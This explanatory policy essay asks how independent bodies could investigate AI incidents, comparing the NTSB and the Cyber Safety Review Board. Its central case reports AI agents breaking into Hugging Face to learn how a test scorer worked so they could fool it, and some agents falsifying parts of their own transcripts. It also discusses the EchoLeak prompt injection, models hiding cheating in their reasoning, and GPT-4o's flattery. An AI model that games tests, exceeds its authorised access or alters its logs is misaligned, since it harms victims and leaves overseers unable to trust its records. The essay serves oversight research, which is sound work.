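# Independent investigation of AI incidents: who could attribute them, and what access to logs and weights it would take

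## What an investigation of an AI incident has to establish

An AI incident investigation examines what an AI system did, who set it going and why it acted as it did, after it has caused harm or come close. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, published a *Security incident disclosure* (2026) about a break-in that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know which model had taken them. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder ran on its own models, which it had been testing internally for hacking ability.

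The gap closed because OpenAI's staff found the connection and the company chose to publish it. If either step had been missing, outsiders might have kept guessing for much longer, because whoever built or ran an AI system holds most of the evidence about its conduct. Other fields have given such inquiries to bodies outside the companies involved. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, since disbanded, reviewed major hacks. In a September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) recommends that governments require independent investigations of serious AI incidents and near misses. Whether an outside body could carry out such an investigation depends first on what it would have to find out.

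### The basic terms, on a small example

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to follow up on late deliveries, and an employee asks it to find order 4417. The agent opens the courier's public tracking page, which is blank. It then searches the shop's old email, finds a password for the courier's staff portal, logs in, and reports that the sofa is in a depot in Leeds. Nobody at the shop notices anything odd, but the courier sees that someone has used a staff account from an IP address it does not recognise.

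An AI agent is a model with tools, here a browser and a mailbox, that takes many steps on its own toward a task. Ordinary code, known as scaffolding, carries the model's requests to the tools and the results back. The model is a program that takes in text and computes a continuation. How it responds depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. Developers save the weights repeatedly, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. One product name can cover several checkpoints. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and the model became markedly more flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses this episode.

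Several records of the sofa episode may exist. The company that runs the model on its servers may keep an inference log of the input, the output, the model version and the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. A transcript covers the single run, including the employee's request, the model's written reasoning, and every tool call and its result. The shop's mail server and the other systems around the agent record which account did what, with which password and whose approval, and these entries make up the agent audit trail.

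The written reasoning is the chain of thought. In this case it might read, "The tracking page is empty. The portal password is in the March email. I'll try that." As Ezell and colleagues point out, the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produces its actions, so investigators can't rely on it as a confession.

### Five questions inside one word

Attribution means establishing which system carried out an act, who ran it, what instructions it had, and whether the act resulted from those instructions, a fault, outside manipulation or the system's own choice. A full account would also trace the behaviour back to training. Different parties usually hold the evidence for these five questions. In the table, the developer is the company that trained the model, the deployer is whoever puts it to work (the shop), and the cloud host rents out the machines.

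| Question | Main evidence | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What software performed the acts? | Access logs, commands, files left behind | The victim, and any outside services the agent passed through |
| Which model and checkpoint drove it? | Inference logs, records of which checkpoint ran where | The developer, or the deployer if it runs the model itself |
| Who launched it, with what instructions? | Account records, system prompts, user prompts | The deployer and the cloud host; the developer for its own standing instructions |
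| Did the act follow from the instructions, a software fault, manipulation by a third party, or the model's own choice? | Transcripts, scaffolding logs, everything the agent read | The deployer and the developer, often a part each |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Training data, rewards, change logs, earlier checkpoints | The developer |

Victims can often work out what kind of software attacked them. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its log and described an agent framework, apparently built on a security-research tool, that spread thousands of small actions over short-lived machines. It could not identify the model, because the same framework can run on many different models and only the commands reach the victim. Its disclosure guessed that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one without any, but neither guess was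 quite right.

The identification came from matching evidence held by both companies. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its cleanup and had come across one of OpenAI's hostnames in its own investigation.

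Even then, attributing the incident to "OpenAI's models" was incomplete. An unreleased research model had done most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, had done some of it. By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported that the whole research family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint from that family, with little traffic, and shut it down too. If a developer can overlook a checkpoint for six days during an emergency, an outsider with only a product name has little chance of identifying the specific models involved.

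To find out who launched an agent, investigators have to trace accounts, some of which may belong to bystanders. OpenAI's agents worked partly from a container that an unrelated customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, so Modal's records would point to that customer. Establishing what instructions an agent received is harder still, because several parties write them. A chatbot's user sees his own messages but usually not the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of them. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a change to the system prompt. Ezell and colleagues use the case as an example of a failure that starts with the developer's wording. The instructions in the July attack were also private at first. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*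 (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists the prompts and incentives among the things the public still did not know after OpenAI's announcement.

An investigation also has to establish why the agent acted as it did. In the case of the courier's portal, four different causes would leave the same entry in the courier's log. The employee may have written in the instructions that any means would do. The scaffolding may have been faulty, perhaps filling in a stored password when the model had asked only for the tracking page. A third party may have prompted the login by planting a line in an email that the agent was bound to read. Or the model may have used the password as a way to get its task done, without any of these causes.

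"Choice" in the last case means that the instructions left the act open, the code worked as designed and nobody steered the agent from outside. The word implies nothing about whether the agent has a mind, and Ezell and colleagues attach the same caveat to what they call an agent's "cognitive errors". A choice of means (using the password to locate the sofa) differs from a choice of ends (copying the courier's customer list, which nobody wanted). In practice, the line between instruction and choice is unclear. Telling a model with reduced safeguards to solve a hacking exercise does not instruct it to attack a real company, but it does make such an attack more likely.

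EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, meant that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant hand over confidential data. Ezell and two colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Those two failures probably call for different repairs. To tell which one occurred, they wrote, an investigator would need the email the assistant took in, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and documentation of the defences and the later patch.

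The obvious explanation of a motive can also be wrong. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation a week later, alongside Hugging Face's forensic findings. In August METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, concluded instead in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought and relied heavily on AI agents to review them.

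That is better evidence than the victim's logs, though it still rests largely on what the agents wrote. Training can make such evidence unreliable. Ezell and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

The developer holds nearly all the evidence about how a behaviour arose in training. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that subject. In July METR had asked for much more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted outside researchers to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough investigations, it proposed removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Even that much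 access might not establish the cause. OpenAI had every record of GPT-4o's training, yet it could only hypothesise that several changes, each of which had looked good on its own, may have combined to cause the model's flattery.

### Safety investigations and other inquiries

One incident can lead to several inquiries with different aims. A safety investigation looks for causes in order to prevent a recurrence, and does not assign blame or liability. In the sofa case, it might find that the shop's mailbox held working passwords, that nothing limited which sites the agent could log in to, and that the model had learned in training to treat any password it found as one it was allowed to use.

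Suppose the courier calls the police, as Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement. A criminal inquiry looks for a person or company that committed an offence, so the detectives may stop investigating if nobody told the agent to log in. A regulator's enforcement action depends on whether a company broke a rule, and it can end just as early. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A ruling of that kind does not explain what caused the incident.

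In an evaluation before release, testers set up situations and measure what a model can do, or tends to do, to predict how it will behave. METR both runs these evaluations and investigates incidents, and the skills overlap. But even a well-measured tendency to try passwords it finds does not establish that a model tried one on a particular night for a particular customer.

Incident databases collect many events and can show trends. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* similarly defines reporting systems as processes for collecting information about safety- and rights-related events. But the information collected is often limited. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw their cases from news articles, so they lack the activity logs, system details and tool information that Ezell and colleagues consider necessary for finding causes.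 Broad categories can also hide a cause even when the facts are public. For example, a database may put two crashes of the same self-driving car under one heading, even if one involved unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, therefore proposes that companies be required to report certain incidents, that anyone else be able to report voluntarily, and that a separate independent agency investigate the root causes of significant incidents. Arnold and Llerena argue that investigation is needed because authorities will often not know which details they need until after a serious event. A form with a date and a short summary won't help them then, so they need powers to obtain the missing information.

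### Six conditions for a finding others can rely on

An independent body could answer the five questions credibly only if six conditions were all met. Strength in one would not make up for the absence of another.

1. The investigator has no stake in the answer. A developer that examines its own model has reasons to prefer a badly built test over a general tendency as the explanation, however honest its staff.
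2. Someone recorded the acts. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which, by default, the developer stores no prompts or outputs at all, as Ezell and colleagues note.
3. The records are unaltered. The company could have edited them, and so could the agent: METR found that some of the July agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts.
4. The records can be tied to a particular model. A transcript with a model's name at the top does not prove that this checkpoint wrote it.
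5. The investigator can compel their production. METR's team worked at OpenAI's invitation, on a period that OpenAI had defined and on questions the two had agreed.
6. Those who must act on the finding believe it. They may include courts, rival developers and foreign governments, most of whom will never see the raw evidence.

The conditions matter more for some questions than for others. The courier may need little beyond its own logs to conclude that an agent, and not a human thief, was in its portal. Identifying the checkpoint requires the developer's records and some way to link them to a set of weights. The hardest question is whether the model chose the act, because answering it requires ruling out the alternatives, and even one missing stretch of transcript could have contained an instruction from someone else.

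## Why air accident findings are believed

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after it took off from Portland, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined that four bolts meant to secure the panel were already missing when the airline received the plane, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Boeing's engineers took part in the inquiry, and the company had strong commercial reasons to prefer a different finding, but it had no vote on the finding.

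In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the NTSB attributes its influence to a reputation for objectivity and thoroughness. Much of that reputation comes from rules, most of them in title 49 of the U.S. Code. A legislature could adopt some of these rules for AI incidents without adopting the rest.

### Independence and legal powers

The NTSB began in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also housed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. Its investigators could therefore have had to report that their own department had approved a bad design. Congress separated the NTSB from the department in 1974. Under the U.S. Code's *General organization* (section 1111), the president appoints five members with the Senate's consent, at most three of them from one party, and may remove a member for inefficiency,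 neglect of duty or malfeasance. Other agencies may join an investigation, but the U.S. Code's *General authority* (section 1131) bars them from taking part in the decision on probable cause.

The protection against removal has looked weaker lately. In March 2026 the White House dismissed an NTSB member, Todd Inman, well before his term ended, citing reports of drinking on the job and harassment, which he denies (Transport Topics, *White House Says It Fired NTSB Member Over Misconduct*). He was the second member dismissed early, as Epstein (2026) notes in *Another NTSB Board Member Prematurely Dismissed*. Whether or not the reports about Inman are true, a body that investigates AI companies would have trouble convincing foreign governments of its findings if a president could dismiss its members at will.

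The NTSB can get evidence without anyone's cooperation. It can subpoena witnesses and documents from anywhere in the United States, and if a company ignores the subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. The Cyber Safety Review Board never had subpoena power. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* (section 1134), NTSB investigators may enter an accident site and inspect any related record, including electronic ones. The NTSB alone decides who tests a part, what kind of test they run and who watches.

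In May 2024 Congress added a clause to section 1134 that lets the NTSB demand from manufacturers and their suppliers any recorded information about an accident, whatever it needs to decode that information, and the design data to run its own simulations. The clause would suit software rather well. For an AI incident, the counterpart might be the transcripts, the documentation of the log format, and enough of the system to run it again.

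Aircraft operators must also start preserving evidence before an investigator arrives. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the operator must keep the wreckage, recordings, maintenance records and its internal memoranda about the accident until the NTSB releases them. METR had no comparable rule to rely on when it examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Companies as parties to the investigation

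The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025, and it receives more than 1,300 new accident and incident cases from within the United States each year. It can't employ a specialist in every engine and autopilot, so it relies on outside ones. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency designates companies and other organisations as parties if they can supply expertise that the investigation needs. Only the FAA has a right to take part.

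Party experts help gather and check the facts. They must follow the NTSB's instructions, and a company that withholds information can lose its party status. Lawyers and people who represent claimants or insurers may not serve, and every representative certifies on the NTSB's party form that they are not there to prepare for litigation. A party that reviews its own procedures after the accident must tell the investigator in charge and hand over the results. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also allows companies to propose findings and a probable cause in writing. The NTSB's staff write the analysis, and its members vote on it.

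This system puts companies that may be at fault on the investigating team. A 1999 RAND study commissioned by the NTSB raised that concern, because the companies with the most expertise often also face the largest lawsuits. The risk is limited because the parties rarely want the same answer. An airline would like the engine to be at fault, the engine maker would like it to be the maintenance, and the pilots' union has its own view. When they all examine the same part together, each has a reason to object if another misrepresents what they found. In the July attack, such a system would have given Hugging Face's engineers the same transcripts as OpenAI's.

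A party also has less to fear from the result than it would in court. Federal regulations describe an NTSB investigation as fact-finding with no adverse parties, and it does not aim to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. It results in a "probable cause", a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The finding can still be critical of those involved. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* reports that the probable cause included a helicopter route too close to a runway, an overloaded control tower and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of instrument errors.

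Section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code keeps every part of an NTSB report out of civil suits for damages. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014) makes clear that this covers only the report containing the NTSB's determinations, and the party form warns that facts from the investigation may still end up in litigation. The text of the rule also doesn't extend to criminal prosecutions. A similar rule for AI incidents would therefore give developers some reason to be candid, but it would not give them immunity.

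### What the public gets to see

The NTSB publishes much of the evidence along with its conclusion. It puts its factual reports in a public docket, where outsiders can check its reasoning against them. For the Washington collision, it also held an investigative hearing that lasted 33 hours over three days, and its members concluded the case at a public meeting.

Cockpit sound is the main exception. Under section 1114 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB may release only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, and not the recording itself. A court can let a party to a lawsuit hear the recording only if it finds, after a private review, that a fair trial requires it, and the court must then issue an order limiting how the recording is used. Pilots accept a permanent microphone in the cockpit partly because of these limits. An AI agent's transcript raises a similar privacy problem, because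 many of the prompts and files in it belong to customers who had nothing to do with the incident.

Careful releases can still expose information they were meant to withhold. AVweb's *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System* reports that the NTSB temporarily took its whole docket system offline after learning that new computational methods could rebuild cockpit audio from published images of the sound spectrum. Agent transcripts may be even harder to redact, because a password or a customer's name can appear anywhere in them.

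Trade secrets get weaker protection than cockpit audio recordings. A company marks the pages it considers confidential, and the NTSB gives it at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment before disclosing them. The NTSB can publish the material over the company's objection if a key finding depends on it.

The NTSB has no power to regulate or punish, and its recommendations aren't binding. But the Secretary of Transportation must answer each one addressed to him within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, and the NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the answer. This is sometimes enough to get action, as in March 2025, when the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the airspace around Washington and the Secretary acted on them immediately.

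The same collision is also the best recent example of the system failing, because it shows that people can believe a finding and still not act on it. For about two decades the NTSB has urged the FAA to require ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, but the FAA has not done so. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the collision would not have happened if the airliner had carried one. By then the NTSB had issued 50 recommendations from the case and the Senate had unanimously passed a bill to mandate the receivers, but leading members of the House objected, partly over the cost to private pilots.

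### Flight recorders

Most of what investigators know about the last minutes of a flight comes from recorders that regulators ordered airlines to install long before. The United States has required flight data recorders on large, high-altitude airliners since 1958 and cockpit voice recorders since the 1960s. International standards require other countries' airlines to carry them too.

| | Flight data recorder | Cockpit voice recorder |
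|---|---|---|
| Required contents | At least 88 measurements on US airliners built since August 2002, among them altitude, airspeed, heading, control positions and engine settings | The pilots' microphones, radio traffic and the general sound of the cockpit |
| Minimum length kept | The last 25 hours of operation | The last two hours; a law of May 2024 raises this to 25 hours, with until 2030 to refit older airliners |

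Both devices have to survive crashes that destroy the aircraft. Under the technical standard that the FAA uses, each memory unit must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, and a month under 6,000 metres of seawater.

The two-hour minimum for voice recordings was too short in the Alaska Airlines case. The plane landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time, and the recording of the blowout was overwritten. The NTSB had no cockpit sound from the blowout, even though the recorder worked and the agency had full legal authority over it. Anyone drafting a retention rule for AI agents should probably assume that people will notice incidents late.

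### When a crash may be deliberate

NTSB investigations normally take priority over those of other federal agencies, with one exception under Section 1131(a)(2) of the U.S. Code. If the Attorney General, in consultation with the NTSB's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, the NTSB must relinquish priority to the FBI, though it may continue its own investigation. If a federal law enforcement agency tells the NTSB that it merely suspects such an act, the NTSB keeps priority but must make sure the evidence is preserved.

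The rule works fairly well for aircraft because a deliberate crash has a human culprit, but an incident caused by an AI agent may not have one. Criminal law applies to people and companies, and no US statute treats a model as either. Suppose a model breaks into a server because that helps with its task, and nobody instructed or manipulated it to do so. Under the statute's wording, there was no intentional criminal act, so the safety investigators would keep the case. If an employee ordered the break-in, or a stranger planted the instruction in an email, the FBI would lead. The choice of lead investigator would therefore depend on who or what was responsible, and someone would have to make that choice before responsibility was established.

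After the July attack, an Attorney General who knew only what Hugging Face knew at first would reasonably have suspected a criminal using a model as a tool, but the attack came from a test inside OpenAI. Section 1131 has no provision for returning priority to the NTSB when a suspicion of crime fades.

A wrong guess would do harm, because prosecutors keep evidence confidential for a trial, and an engineer who would talk freely to a safety investigator may, on a lawyer's advice, say nothing to the FBI. Developers would also have a reason to blame an unknown manipulator, since that would place the fault outside the company and move the inquiry onto the less public track.

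It seems better to reserve the handover to the FBI for evidence of human intent than to extend it to cases in which the machine itself seems to have intended the act. Extending it would remove the safety body from the incidents where its skills matter most, since detectives look for a person with a motive and have no particular expertise in why training produced a behaviour. It also seems better to preserve everything for both inquiries from the first day, and to let the safety body go on examining the model while the FBI examines the people. Recklessness would still fall outside the rule, which covers only intentional acts. A developer who ran a dangerous test carelessly might face charges someday, but the safety body would keep the investigation.

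### Two crashes with disputed intent

Investigators have had to judge intent from machine records before. On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people aboard. Because the plane came down in international waters, Egypt was responsible for the inquiry, which it delegated to the NTSB.

A remotely operated US Navy vehicle brought up both recorders that November. On the voice recording the relief first officer, alone in the cockpit, says repeatedly in Arabic, "I rely on God." The flight data show the autopilot disconnecting and the throttles moving to idle. The elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the plane up or down, move to push the nose down. The captain returns, asks what is happening and tells his colleague to pull with him. The left and right elevators then move in opposite directions, and the engines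 shut down. All of this took less than a minute.

In its 2002 report, the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and said it had not determined the reason for them. Egypt's civil aviation authority had the same recordings but considered a mechanical failure in the elevator controls more likely. It did not accept that a common religious phrase was evidence of a plan. The NTSB had tested several combinations of elevator failures on the ground and in simulations, and none matched the recorded sequence.

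The American case is much stronger on what moved the controls, but both sides were interpreting a few words when they tried to explain why. The NTSB named the act and the person and left the motive open, which is probably the most that the evidence allowed. An AI investigator could be in a similar position, with a record of the model's act that nearly everyone accepts and a chain of thought that may not give the actual reason for it.

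Two weeks after the crash, the NTSB was preparing to hand the case to the FBI, but Egyptian officials objected and the NTSB kept it. Congress wrote the current clause on such handovers a year later, in November 2000.

The other crash was that of SilkAir flight 185, a Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore that dived into a river in Sumatra on 19 December 1997, killing all 104 people aboard. The voice recorder had stopped several minutes before the dive and the data recorder less than a minute before it. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee led the investigation and reported in December 2000 that it had found no evidence to explain the crash.

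The NTSB had taken part because the plane was American-made, and it reached a different conclusion. It wrote that the evidence was consistent with someone deliberately manipulating the controls, most likely the captain. The tail trim had been at the nose-down limit of its electric control, no mechanical fault seemed to account for the flight path, and someone pulling circuit breakers could explain why the two recorders stopped at different times. The Indonesian committee treated the gap in the recordings as missing evidence, while the NTSB treated it as evidence about who was responsible. That inference is reasonable in a cockpit with two people, but it would be riskier with an agent's log, which can break off because of a full disk, a retention setting, the agent or an employee.

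In 2004 a Los Angeles jury blamed yet another cause, a defective valve in the rudder controls, and ordered the valve's manufacturer, Parker Hannifin, to pay about $44 million to the families of three victims. The jurors had not heard the conclusions of either national investigation. Keeping safety reports out of court protects cooperation with investigators, but it also lets a court settle on a different cause without addressing their reasons.

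Disputes about intent may also keep findings from being published. *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, quotes the safety director of IATA, the airlines' trade association, who says that only about half of accidents investigated under international rules get a published final report. The head of the Flight Safety Foundation told Reuters that the usual reason is a shortage of qualified staff, but that some cases are sensitive because they involve suspected intentional downings. China has still not published a final report on the China Eastern crash of 2022. US law partly remedies this by requiring the NTSB to release its own records of a foreign investigation after two years, even if the other country has published nothing.

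### How far the analogy holds

Airliners rarely crash, so a small agency can spend a year or more on a single case. So many AI agents are already running that even a low rate of trouble could produce more cases than an investigator could handle. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident, but it selects which highway crashes to investigate, and it can take on other accidents if they are catastrophic or keep recurring. An AI body could also select cases that are catastrophic or recurring. Judging by the NTSB's latest annual report, it would still need more staff than its founders expect. The report has about twenty pages listing required rail and pipeline investigations that the agency did not complete.

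Aircraft also have a certified design. Investigators could call the four missing bolts a defect because an approved drawing required them, but there is no such drawing for a model's weights. Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and investigators can compare a model's conduct with them, but no regulator has approved these documents. Pilots give a better reason to think AI incidents can be investigated, because they have no certified design either and the NTSB regularly investigates their decisions. However, EgyptAir 990 and SilkAir 185 show that pilots' decisions are also what air investigators find hardest to agree on.

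Air accident investigators also have physical wreckage. A manufacturer can't alter a fractured bolt at the bottom of a river, but an AI company under investigation could edit the logs on its own servers. However, every party can have an exact copy of digital evidence, and an investigator who obtains the weights can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, which nobody could do with the first officer of flight 990. These repeats would show how often the model behaves as it did in the incident, but they would not prove why it did so that time.

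The most serious difference is that AI lacks a regulator. The FAA certifies aircraft, enforces the recorder rules and receives recommendations. An AI investigator could do without some of this. The NTSB has addressed its 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, and a persuasive public finding can influence customers and insurers as well as governments. But the NTSB never had the authority to require recorders on aircraft. Regulators required them, decades before the crashes in question. An AI body with the NTSB's subpoena power could demand a developer's log of a customer's agent and learn that the developer had never stored one because of the terms of the customer's contract.

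## The Cyber Safety Review Board and the bodies proposed to follow it

The United States has tried once to copy the NTSB for computer security. In December 2020 investigators found that Russian spies had entered federal agencies' networks through an update from the software company SolarWinds. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, directing the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board to study major hacks and recommend how to prevent similar ones. The department did so that September, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of DHS that helps defend civilian federal networks.

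Researchers had similar ideas. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, called for a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, and in 2021 Robert Knake, Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler described how aviation's ways of learning from accidents could work for cyber incidents. But Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official who directed cybersecurity policy at the R Street Institute, said in the think tank's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?* that the timelines alone would make a "cyber NTSB" almost impossible. Time turned out not to be the main obstacle, as the Board finished its review of a hack of Microsoft in just over seven months, which would be quick for an air crash investigation.

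### A board of people with other jobs

In January 2024 all 15 members of the Board had other jobs, as Wheeler, who runs a security company, pointed out at a hearing that month (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Some members were officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and others came from technology and security companies. The chair, Robert Silvers, was a senior DHS official, and his first deputy, Heather Adkins, was a security executive at Google. Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked this way, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer would investigate plane crashes.

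The Board could request evidence but had no power to compel it. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* calls it a "uniquely constituted advisory body". The Board was set up under an executive order, so no statute protected its members from dismissal.

DHS asked Congress to change some of this in April 2023. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have given the Board permanent staff, a legal basis and subpoena power. The Board would have had to request voluntary cooperation before issuing a subpoena. If the chair thought the response deficient, two thirds of the federal members voting could have approved one. Members from industry could have recommended a subpoena but not deliberated or voted on it, to prevent companies from using the Board to obtain a competitor's files.

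The draft also gave companies a reason to hand over information before the Board subpoenaed it. Regulators could not have acted against a company using only what it had submitted voluntarily, and courts could not have admitted the submission as evidence against it. Documents that the Board obtained by subpoena would have had no such protection. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would still have let the Secretary of Homeland Security appoint every member and decide which parts of a report to share, and it would not have let the Board subpoena government agencies.

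### Log4j and Lapsus$

The Board's first report, in July 2022, was about a flaw in Log4j, free code that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. The flaw let attackers run commands on other people's machines. The Board could reconstruct how volunteers learned of the flaw and repaired it, since much of that happened in public. It had more trouble finding out how often attackers had used the flaw, because many organisations did not keep track and few had to report anything.

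The second review, published in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of extortionists, some of them teenagers, who had tricked their way into large companies. British police had already arrested several suspects, so the Board did not need to find the culprits, and it made ten recommendations. The Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) notes that hackers used similar techniques against the casino companies Caesars and MGM in September 2023, a month after the review came out. The attacks suggest that the Board had identified a real weakness, but they are not evidence that anyone had fixed it in time.

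### The Microsoft review

The third review is the closest precedent for an AI incident because it was the only one in which a single company held most of the evidence. In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

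Storm-0558 got in with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The email service accepted any login token signed with a valid key, so the group could make its own tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains why such an old key still worked. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it stopped replacing consumer keys that year after a major outage linked to the manual process, and it had no automatic alert for old keys. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for business and government mailboxes too.

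The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, and suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider putting new features on hold until security improved substantially. Government advisory bodies rarely criticise a large supplier this strongly. The Board had no power to compel evidence, so it relied on Microsoft's briefings and written answers and on information from other organisations and experts.

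The Board also got Microsoft to correct a wrong explanation. In a September 2023 blog post, the company wrote that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November but didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

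The Board never learned how the key was stolen, because Microsoft did not know. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when it was made and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and assigned a team to each. Nine months later the teams were still working. Microsoft suspected a connection with a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group had got into its network through the compromised device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. It gave the Board no specific evidence for this, and its only reason was that it knew of no other break-in by that group.

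A subpoena would probably not have helped the Board find out how the key was taken. The Board believed that Microsoft had answered all its questions as well as it could, and Microsoft had no logs showing the key in a crash dump or anyone taking it from one. The start date of the email theft is also uncertain, because the standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. Microsoft had published 15 May as the date, but the Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier.

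Customers who paid for a premium Microsoft service did have other records. The State Department discovered the intrusion through one of these, a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed. The department's security staff had written their own alert for it, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had raised false alarms before, and this time the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated anyway. On 16 June they contacted Microsoft, which had not noticed the theft. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum level of logging by default, at no extra charge.

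The Board relied mostly on others to identify the attackers. Microsoft, the FBI and CISA described a group with the aims and skills of a state spy service, and Google linked it to a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies. The Board did not test these assessments against raw evidence that readers could see. Many of its footnotes give the source only as "Anonymized", and many others cite a meeting with Microsoft. Outsiders can check much more in an NTSB docket. The findings about Microsoft are still easy to believe, because most of them are admissions that went against the company's interests. An AI developer's account of why its model attacked someone would not always go against the developer's interests, so it could be harder to believe.

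### Criticism and dissolution

Industry members were the most obvious problem. The Board's usual deputy chair worked at Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud services. For the Microsoft review, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, took the role. At the Senate hearing, John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, said that its members disagreed. Some thought that security companies belonged on the Board because they saw attacks nobody else did, while others worried that competitors would use the Board against them.

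Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied that government has conflicts of interest too, because officials certify and buy the systems that fail. He thought a board whose members had no possible conflicts would know too little to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside. That seems the better answer for AI as well, because the people who know the most about frontier models tend to work, or to have worked, for the few companies that build them.

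The Board's choice of cases also drew criticism. Biden's order had named SolarWinds as the subject of the first review, but the Board reviewed Log4j instead. DHS later explained that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. Miller's members thought Log4j was an obvious choice but had more doubts about Lapsus$, partly because the recommendations repeated existing advice. Miller and Herr wanted the Board to publish its criteria for selecting cases. Herr also wanted it to study specific incidents and the failures behind them rather than hacking groups.

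The witnesses disagreed most about subpoenas. Miller called them premature because CISA was still writing rules that would require companies to report incidents, and he expected subpoenas to damage the agency's cooperation with industry. Herr compared an incident report to the tab on a folder and an investigation to the folder's contents. Wheeler opposed subpoenas for the Board as it stood but supported them for an independent agency. When a senator asked what obstacles the Board had met without them, she said the real answers often lay about three layers deeper than what companies provided, and that a lawyer had once told her to shut up while she was trying to contain a breach. She did not name a company that had refused to cooperate.

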